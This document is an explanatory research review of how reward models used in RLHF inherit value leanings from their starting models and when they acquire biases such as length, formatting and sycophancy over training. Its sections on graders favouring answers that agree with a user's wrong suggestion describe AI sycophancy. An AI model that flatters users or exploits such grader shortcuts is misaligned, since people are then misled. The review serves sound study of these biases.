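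They then compared the models without a word list, by treating the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The formula for the ideal end point of RLHF gives a policy's new probabilities from its old ones and the grader's scores. Solved for the score, it becomes

score = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

The formula works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is called an implicit reward. (Christian and colleagues print β where their own formula implies 1/β, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

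In practice, the raw log-ratio mostly picks out tokens that neither model would write. Suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1, while a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁹ in Llama. The log-ratio is −1.79 for "Love" and 6.91 for the meaningless token. To correct for this, they multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities p and q:

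weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Love" now scores −0.63, and the meaningless token scores almost exactly zero. In a validation test, Gemma was fine-tuned to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score ranked all ten words highest.

In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first of the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above the symbol for bold type. The tokens did not divide perfectly into agency words on Llama's side and communion words on Gemma's, since "Friend" ranked sixth on Llama's side. But "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

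The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" mostly grew with model size, which Christian and colleagues interpret as a stronger effect in larger models. But larger models may only be more certain of their favourite answer. The score for "Freedom", which compares Llama 3.2 3B with a Gemma model, was 0.50 for the 2B Gemma, 0.83 for the 9B and 1.29 for the 27B. Llama's probability for "Freedom" was the same each time, so the score rose only because the larger Gemma models gave the word a lower probability. A model that answers "Love" almost every time would raise the score in this way even if it valued freedom no less than a smaller model does.

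An implicit reward also describes what two models tend to write, which may not match how a grader built on either model would judge an answer. Razin and colleagues studied why rewards computed from a language model's probabilities generalise poorly, and concluded that seemingly minor design choices can have a large effect. The log-ratios are therefore good evidence that the leaning existed before preference training, but they don't reliably show how strong it would be in a grader.

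### Following the gap through training

Public graders differ in size, data and training method. To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own graders from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same training pairs and settings for both. The main runs used the Skywork dataset and ended at step 9,578.

The two graders differed in the same direction as the public ones, and the gap was widest at step 1,000, the first checkpoint. It stopped narrowing between steps 3,000 and 4,000, about a third of the way through the run, and never closed. The plotted curves come from one prompt and one run per starting model, so they don't show how much the gap varies across random seeds.

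Christian and colleagues also listed the agency and communion words whose ranks changed most between the first and last checkpoints. In the Gemma grader, agency words such as "choice" rose, and "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama grader, "compromises", "marriages" and "families" rose, and "accuracy" and "decision" fell. Each grader moved towards the other's starting preferences. Some of this movement would happen even if training changed the ranks at random, because a word near the top of the ranking has more room to fall than to rise.

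The next table lists the five highest-scoring tokens from the whole vocabulary at each checkpoint, leaving out repeats that differ only in capitalization or spacing. It includes a third grader, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Starting model | Step 1,000 | Step 9,578 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | sonder, Starlight, Stardust | Wonder, sonder, Possibility |
| Llama | imagination, curiosity, Unlimited, satisfying | groot, LOVE, .SUCCESS, LIFE, imagination |
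| Qwen | Instruction, Giving, Learning, Information, Understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, Create, Learning, help, Creators |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

By the end of training, the Llama grader had come to rank "LOVE" near the top, although it still ranked agency words higher than the Gemma grader did. The Qwen grader's top-ranked token was a fragment of "merchantability", a word common in software licences. Oddities like this appear at the top of a ranking, so the typical rank of a whole list of words is a safer measure than the top-ranked token.

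The ranking of individual tokens was also less settled than the averages. Kendall's τ between the ranking at step 4,000 and the final ranking was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma and Qwen, so about 12 percent of token pairs in the Llama grader, and 7 or 8 percent in the other two, were still in the reverse of their final order.

### What happened before the first checkpoint

A tenth of the run was over by step 1,000, so the gap may have been wider at some point than the widest one recorded.

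The gap in scores also can't have been there from the start if the reward heads began with random weights, as new heads usually do. At step 0, such a grader ranks words arbitrarily. The gap must have formed within the first 1,000 steps, while the heads were learning to score hidden states that already differed between the two language models. On this account, the starting model determined which preferences the grader learned first, but didn't pass any preference intact into the scores. Later training pairs then partly corrected those early preferences.

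Checkpoints from the first few hundred steps would test this account. If it is right, the gap should start at a random value, grow quickly in the direction of the starting models' leanings and then shrink. Christian and colleagues do not discuss the unobserved steps as a limitation. They published their training code, so other researchers could repeat the run and save checkpoints more often at the start.

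### More pairs, a third starting model and a different loss

Christian and colleagues tested whether more data would remove the gap by training graders on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified-Feedback. The gap at the end of training was smaller with more data and depended little on the dataset. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

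This result is hard to reconcile with the flat part of the Skywork run. If the gap had settled permanently by step 4,000, longer runs shouldn't have made it smaller. The gap may have stayed flat because training went through the data twice. The first pass ended at step 4,789, so the second half of the run reused the same pairs. The grader would have ranked many of them correctly by then, so they would have produced small updates. New pairs might have kept narrowing the gap.

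Comparing datasets of different sizes doesn't settle this, because larger datasets also meant more training steps. With two passes over the data in batches of 16, training took about 1,600 steps on 13,000 pairs and about 13,000 steps on 106,000 pairs. The ranks would also level off if the learning rate fell towards the end of each run. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two graders for the same number of steps, one on new pairs throughout and the other on repeated pairs.

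The Qwen grader is an exception to the narrowing. It preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma grader did, and this preference seemed to grow slightly during the run. It still differed from the Llama grader even with the largest dataset. If the preference pairs favoured a particular balance between agency and communion, all three graders should have moved towards it. Qwen did not, which suggests that the pairs contain little information about this balance or that the graders learned different things from them. Christian and colleagues describe the Qwen runs as exploratory.

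The graders trained on the most data came from Rui Yang and colleagues, who used more than 630,000 pairs in 2024. Their Llama and Gemma graders still differed strikingly on agency and communion. But Yang and colleagues used a different method, which keeps the language model's vocabulary output and adds a loss term that preserves its ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that this term may have protected the starting model's leanings. The graders that favoured "LOVE" and "freedom" in the 2025 study are also among these graders, so the best-known example of inheritance comes from a method designed to keep part of the starting model. Training two graders on the same 630,000 pairs, one with the extra term and one without, would show how much of the gap is due to it.

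### Did the training settings limit the change?

A preference can persist because it is hard to change or because training did little to change it. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains only two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. At their rank of 32, training adjusts 192,000 numbers for a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix instead of all nine million. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵.

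In their own test of the weighted score, they used low-rank adaptation with a rank of only 8 to make Gemma favour words about authority, and afterwards the model answered every test prompt with one of the ten chosen words. So a low rank doesn't by itself prevent a large change in values. But they trained that model for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate for the graders, on examples that all favoured authority words. The graders' lower learning rate and mixed data could still be reasons why they changed so little.

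Christian and colleagues don't discuss low-rank adaptation as a limitation, but the difference between Llama and Gemma also appeared in the public graders, which several developers trained with different methods and data. Inheritance is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one set of settings. However, its size and duration, and the estimate of 100,000 pairs, could still depend on the settings used. Repeating the Skywork runs with all weights trainable, or at a higher learning rate, would test this.

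### From one word to whole answers

Graders normally score paragraphs, and their training pairs contain few one-word answers. Because the preference data give less guidance on these answers, the starting model may influence their scores more than it would for ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues give two replies. First, the results held across all 54 prompts in the study of public graders, so they don't depend on one phrasing, but every prompt asks for a single word. Second, the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers. There, they searched for answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that starts from a string of fixed length and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. The best two-token answer it found was "LOVE" between symbols for bold type. One of the longer strings, for "What is the best thing ever?", contained "authentic Love".

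The 2025 paper names only one grader for these searches, the one built on Gemma 2 2B. The longer strings match that grader's one-word preferences, but without a Llama grader for comparison, they aren't evidence that the difference between the two families carries over to longer text. Many of the strings were also ungrammatical, unlike the answers a policy would write. The paper acknowledges that it did not formally test its main hypotheses on longer answers.

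A more direct test would use pairs of ordinary paragraphs that give different advice. One answer to a question about a job offer might stress independence and achievement, and the other family and friends. If the Llama grader scored the first answer higher relative to the second than the Gemma grader did, and this difference narrowed over the same checkpoints, the one-word results would be a good guide to how the graders behave in normal use. The paired answers would need to be similar in length and style, because graders also reward those.

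The answer matters because many developers build the policy and the grader from the same family of models. A policy built on Llama would start with a higher probability for words like "freedom", and training with a Llama grader would raise it further. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy can't prevent this, because the starting policy has the same leaning.

### How could a probability become a score?

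A language model computes the probability of an answer from the hidden state just before the answer. A grader computes its score from the hidden state after the answer, and it no longer has the vocabulary output that produced the probabilities. A word's probability therefore can't pass directly into its score. For the language model and grader to agree, the hidden state after the answer must contain something related to that probability, and the reward head must learn to use it.

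The starting language model might contain a general signal of how well a word fits the question. Human answers that fit the question are usually the better ones, so a head trained on preference pairs would learn to reward this signal. Scores would then follow the starting model's probabilities for every kind of word, which would also explain why common words score higher. Alternatively, the language model might associate particular ideas with each other, such as freedom with greatness, and this association might affect its probabilities and the grader's scores separately. Scores would then follow the probabilities closely for value words but only weakly for other words.

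As a first test, researchers could compare each token's score at every released checkpoint with its probability in the starting model, both for value words and for words of similar frequency unrelated to values. They could also split the change in scores into a part from the head and a part from the representation to see which narrowed the gap after step 1,000. Christian and colleagues write that finding out how values are inherited will require tools for studying the network's internals.

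No published study appears to have reused the checkpoints. *One Bias After Another* (2026) has a related design, though it uses finished graders, which share a training pipeline from Skywork but start from different language models.

### A parallel result in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models that write text (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*). They described situations in which a speaker has to comment on, for example, a cake they privately rate one star out of five, and had the model choose a remark such as "not amazing". They used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being kind and to how the speaker comes across.

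They followed these weights through preference training in eight set-ups, using two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The datasets affected the weights as expected, but the two models did not converge, and Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout. The exception was the measure of the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project. Under one of the algorithms, all four combinations of model and dataset ended near the same value on this measure.

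These results support the finding that the starting model has a lasting influence, but they come from a different task and a different kind of model, so they can't confirm the details for reward models. All eight set-ups began with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which Murthy and colleagues say may have reduced the differences between the starting models before tracking began.

They found only minor differences between the two training algorithms, perhaps because one algorithm's reward model had learned from some of the same preference data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) instead found that the choice of algorithm affected which values a language model ended up with, even when the preference data were the same. They used synthetic preference data so that they could control the values directly. Training reward models on such data would show whether a grader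 keeps its starting model's leaning even when the preference pairs clearly contradict it.

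## When does a grader learn shortcuts such as length?

A shortcut is a surface property that predicts the labels but isn't what the labellers were trying to judge. Answer length is the best-studied example. Labellers choose the longer answer somewhat more often, so a grader can beat chance by rewarding length before it has learned anything about quality. Researchers have measured length bias in many trained graders, but the evidence about when it forms is mostly indirect.

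### Margins over five epochs

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to observe length bias during training. They trained graders from Llama-7B on three datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to a question. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions. For the rejected answer, these could include a request to be unhelpful.

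The table compares each grader with the length heuristic, which always picks the longer answer. The correlations are between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt. For the last two columns, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference, then retrained the graders.

| Dataset | Accuracy of length heuristic | Grader's accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
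|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance but the highest correlation between length and score. Its grader beat the length heuristic by only about six points, so probably little besides length made its scores vary. A high correlation can therefore mean that a grader's other preferences are weak. Researchers tracking length bias during training should record how much the score rises per extra token as well as the correlation.

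To see how the bias arises, Singhal and colleagues trained for five epochs and logged the margin of every training pair at each epoch. They dropped the first epoch to reduce noise and averaged the other four, so a pair with margins of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.3 would average 1.15. They then binned the pairs by average margin and computed the accuracy of the length heuristic in each bin. If margins were unrelated to length, the accuracy in every bin would be close to the accuracy on the whole dataset.

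The accuracy of picking the longer answer rose steadily with the margin. The chosen answer was usually the longer one where the grader was confident and right, and the shorter one where it was confident and wrong. Most pairs had average margins near zero, so the graders still had no clear preference on them after several passes through the data.

In this result, the confident mistakes are stronger evidence of a length shortcut than the confident correct judgments. Longer answers are often more informative, so a grader that judged quality well would also give many of them large positive margins. Good judgment doesn't explain large negative margins as easily, although some may come from mislabeled pairs in which the longer answer was better.

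The study shows that length dominated the graders' confident predictions, but not when it began to. The analysis excludes the first epoch, which covers about 18,000 pairs for WebGPT, 40,000 for RLCD and 100,000 for Stack. Singhal and colleagues normally stopped training after one or two epochs, so the analysis leaves out most or all of the period in which an ordinary grader learns. Averaging the second through fifth epochs also hides any trend across them.

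Shorter training runs slightly narrow the range of times when length bias could have formed. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained graders from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 pairs for one epoch, with a batch size of 16. The ordinary graders ended up with a length bias, which must have formed within about 1,900 steps.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve relating score to answer length. The score rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. A probe set of long answers could therefore miss a bias that is obvious among short ones. They plotted the curve at several training steps, but the fitting started only after an ordinary grader had gone through a warm-up stage, so the curves began after the bias had formed.

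### Before and after training on values

A grader might accidentally reward many properties besides length. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure many of them at once. The researchers used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of answers about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer as having or lacking each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two target features, which the dataset is meant to teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a grader might learn unintentionally.

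They then fitted a linear regression to a grader's scores:

score = (constant for the pair) + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Its coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The constant accounts for whatever the two answers share, including the prompt.

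They applied this to two small public graders from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about answer and summary quality, and the later one on those three plus the Anthropic pairs.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Imprint of eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Pairs ranked as the human labels do | 57% | 74% |

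Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 2.09 means an 89 percent probability of preferring the harmless answer, and a margin of −0.85 means about 30 percent. A difference in scale between the two models can't explain the change of sign. It probably doesn't explain the fall in eloquence either, because both models' scores span about 14 or 15 points. At least one unintended feature therefore had less influence on the later model.

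The gain in agreement is the net result of changes in both directions. The later model corrected 26 percent of the pairs and newly misranked 8 percent, while another 18 percent stayed wrong. The newly misranked pairs came from its own training data and make up about one in seven of the pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly.

A reversal isn't necessarily a fault in the grader. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 percent of the pairs that both graders ranked correctly, but on only 47 percent of the reversed pairs. These rates seem to exclude the 73 percent of all pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, since they would otherwise be impossibly high. Many reversed pairs may have doubtful labels, or two answers so similar that a small change in scores swapped them.

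Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1 percent of the dataset in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The later model's agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. When the rewrite made the chosen answer's tone less positive, the odds that the grader would newly misrank the pair rose by 13 percent. Unlike the regression, this test changes the texts, so it is better evidence that tone itself affects the score.

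Comparing two models can show the net change in each imprint, but not the path between them. The imprint of eloquence might have fallen steadily from 1.40 to 0.81, or it might have risen to 2 before later pairs brought it down. Harmlessness could have gained its influence before or after eloquence lost some. Revel and colleagues also don't show that the two models are checkpoints of one run. If OpenAssistant trained the later model from scratch on all the data, the differences show the effect of adding a dataset, not change over time.

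### Memorised pairs and dataset artefacts

More recent work asks which pairs a grader has to see in order to rank them correctly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained graders from Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is

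memorisation = (probability of the right ranking when trained on the pair) − (probability when not)

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a memorisation of 0.5. A pair that follows a general rule the grader has learned might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, and so a memorisation of only 0.05.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from 84 text features and information about the users and the data. To find out which properties go with high memorisation, they then calculated how much each input contributed to each prediction. The predictions explained 39 percent of the variance in memorisation in one dataset and 33 percent in the other.

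The results suggest that the graders learned a general preference for longer, more complex answers and memorised the exceptions. They relied on length and complexity more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. When the chosen answer was the shorter or simpler one, they tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had seen it. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the most strongly memorised pairs had very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the graders favoured compliance on new pairs and had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

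The strongest predictor in PRISM was which model wrote each answer. The answers in the first turn of each conversation come from 21 language models, and the graders favoured the style of particular ones, mostly those that people also preferred. On unseen pairs, accuracy dropped sharply when the rejected answer came from a favoured model. Training on such a pair recovered much of the lost accuracy.

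In the other dataset, Community Alignment, graders did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, and concluded that the graders had memorised a trait of this group. But the same gap would appear if these users' choices were simply harder to predict, because a grader can memorise an unpredictable label without learning anything about who gave it.

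Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the graders memorised pairs with a large gap in user ratings most strongly, although these pairs should be the easiest to rank by a general rule. The training loss for PRISM included the rating gap, which may have contributed, but the same pattern appeared with Community Alignment, where the loss did not include the gap.

All of these measurements come from the end of the third epoch. Accuracy on unseen data was best after the first epoch and then fell, from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. A grader trained for the usual single epoch would probably have memorised less. In the training logs, the loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, so a single pass was enough to leave some memory of individual pairs. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch in all 25 runs would show how quickly memorisation grew,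 without any extra training.

### Biases in five finished graders

The graders in these studies are small or old, so newer graders might not have the same biases. *One Bias After Another* tested five finished graders. Four were close to the best available, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model, apparently the later of the two in *SEAL*.

The length test used school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A grader without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The OpenAssistant grader preferred it more often when it was padded, while several newer graders preferred it less often, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. The developers of these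 newer graders had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. The researchers give the Skywork grader built on Llama as an example of this overcorrection, yet its scores tended to rise with length on the varied answers in RewardBench 2. The rank correlation was 0.267, compared with 0.611 for the OpenAssistant grader. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because longer answers to open questions are often better. Measuring length bias during training therefore requires pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths.

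Other biases were common too. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. In multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied with the position of the correct option. Scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely a text resembled a particular language model's output. For some combinations of grader and language model, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude.

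To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a grader answered correctly without help, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the grader preferred an answer that agreed with the user.

| Grader | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
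| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

An ideal grader would score 0 percent in the middle column and 100 percent in the last. The two 8B Skywork graders share a training pipeline but have different starting models, and their rates of agreeing with wrong suggestions differ by 7 points. The two Llama graders differ in training, and their rates differ by 27.5 points. This suggests that training affected sycophancy more than the starting model did, but the evidence is thin because each comparison rests on two models and the questions varied somewhat between graders.

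Formatting bias is also large in at least one recent grader. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a grader from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork preference data and tested it on RM-Bench, which has a short version of each answer, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with headings, lists and other formatting. Accuracy was 87.6 percent on easy pairs, where the correct answer has the richer style, 70.6 percent on normal pairs, where the styles match, and 42.4 percent on hard pairs, where the incorrect answer has the richer style. When style and correctness conflicted, the grader therefore preferred the incorrect answer more often than not.

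### Inherited, easy or memorised?

A grader may inherit a shortcut from its starting model, as Christian and colleagues found for words about agency and communion. It may instead learn the shortcut first because it is easy, or learn it late by memorising particular pairs. The strength of the shortcut during training would follow a different curve in each case.

| Explanation | First few hundred steps | Later in the run | Effect of changing the starting model |
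|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Appears as soon as the new head works, even if the labels don't favour it | Stays, or shrinks as pairs contradict it | Large |
| Easy | Rises quickly in the direction the labels favour | Levels off, or falls as harder pairs take over | Small, if all the models represent the property clearly |
| Memorised | Close to zero | Grows, especially when pairs repeat | Small |

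After Singhal and colleagues balanced three datasets for length, the grader's preference for long answers disappeared in two of them, WebGPT and Stack. This counts against the idea that graders simply inherit a fixed preference for long answers from Llama-7B. The WebGPT result is weak evidence, because that grader did little better than chance after balancing, but the Stack grader still reached 61.9 percent accuracy. The third dataset, RLCD, fits inheritance better, since the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. However, RLCD's labels depend on which writing instructions produced each answer, so its grader may have learned to reward detail, which would still favour longer answers.

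The direction of length bias also depends on the labels. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between length and score in a grader trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together. When Singhal and colleagues trained a grader only for harmlessness, the correlation was about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. The overcorrected graders in *One Bias After Another* suggest the same link between labels and length bias.

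How easily a grader learns a shortcut could still depend on the starting model, because a new head should learn fastest from differences that are already large in the hidden states. If so, the grader starts training with a readable signal for length, and the labels determine whether it learns to reward or penalise length.

The results for length best fit the idea that graders learn an easy shortcut early. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues' graders had the length bias after a single epoch, and why confident predictions followed length from the second epoch onwards in Singhal and colleagues' runs. When Singhal and colleagues removed the pairs with near-zero margins from one dataset and trained again, the pattern of margins kept its shape, which suggests that a few easy pairs are enough to teach the shortcut.

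In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues calculated new weights for the training pairs to reduce the style bias of their Gemma 2 9B grader. The same weights reduced the bias in graders built on the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, and to a lesser extent in one built on Llama 3.1 8B. Much the same pairs therefore seem to teach the shortcut to different models, although the weaker effect on Llama suggests that the starting model may also matter.

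None of this evidence comes from the first few hundred steps, where the easy-learning explanation makes its most specific prediction. Most of these results would also fit a bias that grew slowly through the whole first epoch.

Late memorising is a poor explanation of length bias. The bias can arise without repeated pairs, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorising counteracted it by teaching graders to correctly rank training pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Their graders had memorised most pairs after three epochs, while Singhal and colleagues' graders still confidently misranked some pairs over five epochs. The reason for this difference is unclear because the studies used different models, data and training settings.

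Memorising could matter more for artefacts such as recruitment wave, which have no obvious surface sign. Model identity is harder to classify. A writing style that appears in thousands of answers is a general cue, so a grader could learn it as early as it learns length. Verhoeven and colleagues' measurements after the third epoch can't show whether a preference for certain styles formed early or grew with repetition.

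### Dating the onset

None of these studies reports when length bias begins during a reward model's training, and none tracks sycophancy or formatting bias across checkpoints. A simple way to track length bias would be to measure accuracy at each checkpoint on two groups of test pairs, those where the chosen answer is longer and those where the rejected answer is longer. Zhao and colleagues already report both accuracies for finished graders. A grader that always preferred the longer answer would score 100 percent on the first group and 0 percent on the second. Its overall accuracy on Zhao and colleagues' test data would be 58 percent, because the chosen answer is longer in 58 percent of those pairs.

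If the grader learns length first because it is easy, accuracy on pairs with a longer rejected answer should fall below 50 percent early in training, then recover as the grader learns about content. Overall accuracy could rise throughout and hide the dip. The easy and hard pairs in RM-Bench would test for the same pattern with formatting. Running them on the checkpoints that Christian and colleagues released would show whether the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs already existed after 16,000 training pairs, and whether it later narrowed.

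Tracking several biases together is harder because shortcuts overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be coupled with length. Suppose answers that agree with the user are 30 tokens longer on average in the probe set. A grader that has only learned to reward length would then appear to become sycophantic at the same checkpoint. Repeating the regression from *SEAL* at every checkpoint, with length as one of the features, would help separate the two biases, but only if the probe set also contains short answers that agree with the user and long ones that don't.

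## How can a real change be told from an artefact of measurement?

A bias score can rise from one checkpoint to the next even when the grader's preferences haven't changed. The grader's scores may have drifted, its margins may have grown, or the rise may be noise that another training run wouldn't repeat. Researchers can check for each of these separately. If a change passes the checks, they still need further experiments to find its cause.

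### Drifting scores

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt x does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call this constant C(x) in *Helping or Herding?*. Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy by comparing the average score of flattering answers to one set of questions with that of neutral answers to another. The gap between the averages can change during training just because C(x) did, so the researcher needs to compare flattering and neutral answers to the same prompts. For the same reason, attributions should break down the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt rather than a single score.

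In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how large this effect can be. They attached ten reward heads to one partly trained copy of Gemma 2B, froze everything below the heads and trained the heads on the same preference pairs. Scores ran from 1 to 20. The chosen answer's score had an average variance across heads of 4.2 to 5.6, depending on the RewardBench category. The margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores had an average variance of 2.37 on Chat, 1.56 on Safety, 0.80 on Chat-Hard and 0.09 on Reasoning. Much of the disagreement in raw scores was therefore an offset shared by both answers, which doesn't affect preferences.

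Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads' preferences were much more consistent on Reasoning. However, Xie and colleagues found that the two answers in a Reasoning pair tend to have very similar hidden states. Any head gives such answers similar scores. A variance of 0.09 is a standard deviation of 0.3, which is enough to reverse the order of two answers if the typical margin is 0.2. Counting how often the heads disagree about which answer is better would show whether their preferences were more consistent.

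### Growing margins

Margins usually grow during training, and attributions grow with them. Suppose a feature for bulleted lists contributes 0.2 to an average margin of 1.0 early in training, and 0.4 to an average margin of 4.0 at the end. Its contribution has doubled, but its share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent. The absolute contribution determines how strongly the grader pushes a policy towards lists, if the penalty for moving away from the starting policy stays fixed. The share better indicates how much lists matter compared with everything else the grader rewards.

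Dividing by each pair's own margin doesn't work well, because some margins are close to zero. It is safer to divide by the average size of the margins on ordinary held-out pairs at the same checkpoint:

bias score = (average margin between answers with and without the property) / (average size of the margin on ordinary pairs)

Nadaf's library instead reports Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. This also corrects for scale, but it can rise without any growth in the bias if the spread shrinks. Comparing different graders needs a correction like this. On the same helpfulness pairs, the average margin was 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM, so a contribution of 0.05 would be negligible in Skywork but most of the margin in ArmoRM.

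Scale-free measures can give a bias score far from zero at step 0, before any training has happened. A new head with random weights produces small margins, but the ratio of two small numbers can be large. If long answers differ from short ones along a common direction, a random head will score one kind higher quite consistently. Which kind it scores higher, and so the sign of the bias score, depends on the random seed.

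### Dating an onset

The onset of a bias is the first checkpoint at which its score passes a threshold fixed in advance. The score crossed the threshold somewhere between that checkpoint and the one before, so the onset can only be dated to an interval. The first interval in the runs by Christian and colleagues is 1,000 steps long. Saving at steps 5, 10, 20, 40 and so on adds few checkpoints and dates every early change to within a factor of two.

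The choice of threshold also matters. The table gives hypothetical scores for two biases at six checkpoints.

| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.1, length bias begins between steps 50 and 100, and agreement bias between steps 100 and 200. With a threshold of 0.3, agreement bias still begins between steps 100 and 200, but length bias begins between steps 400 and 800, so the order reverses even though the data are the same. Noise can also change the measured onset. If each score has a margin of error of 0.06, the length score of 0.14 at step 100 could really be 0.08, which is below the 0.1 threshold and would move the onset to the next interval. A claim that one bias came before another is only convincing if it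 holds for several reasonable thresholds.

The learning-rate schedule can also shift the step at which a change appears. Many runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. With a linear warm-up over 100 steps, the learning rates of the first t steps add up to about t²/200 times the peak rate. A change that needs the equivalent of 40 steps at the peak rate would therefore happen at about step 89 instead of step 40. Late in the run, a falling learning rate flattens every curve, even if the grader still has more to learn. Plotting scores against the sum of the learning rates so far, as well as against the step, makes both effects visible.

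Some sudden changes come from the metric. If 100 margins all rise steadily from −0.05 to 0.05 between two checkpoints, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100 percent, although the average margin rises by only 0.1. Barez and colleagues describe a long-running dispute over this effect in language models, where exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous measures. They also warn that a smooth overall loss curve isn't evidence against a sudden change, because most such changes are too small to show in it.

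### Differences between training runs

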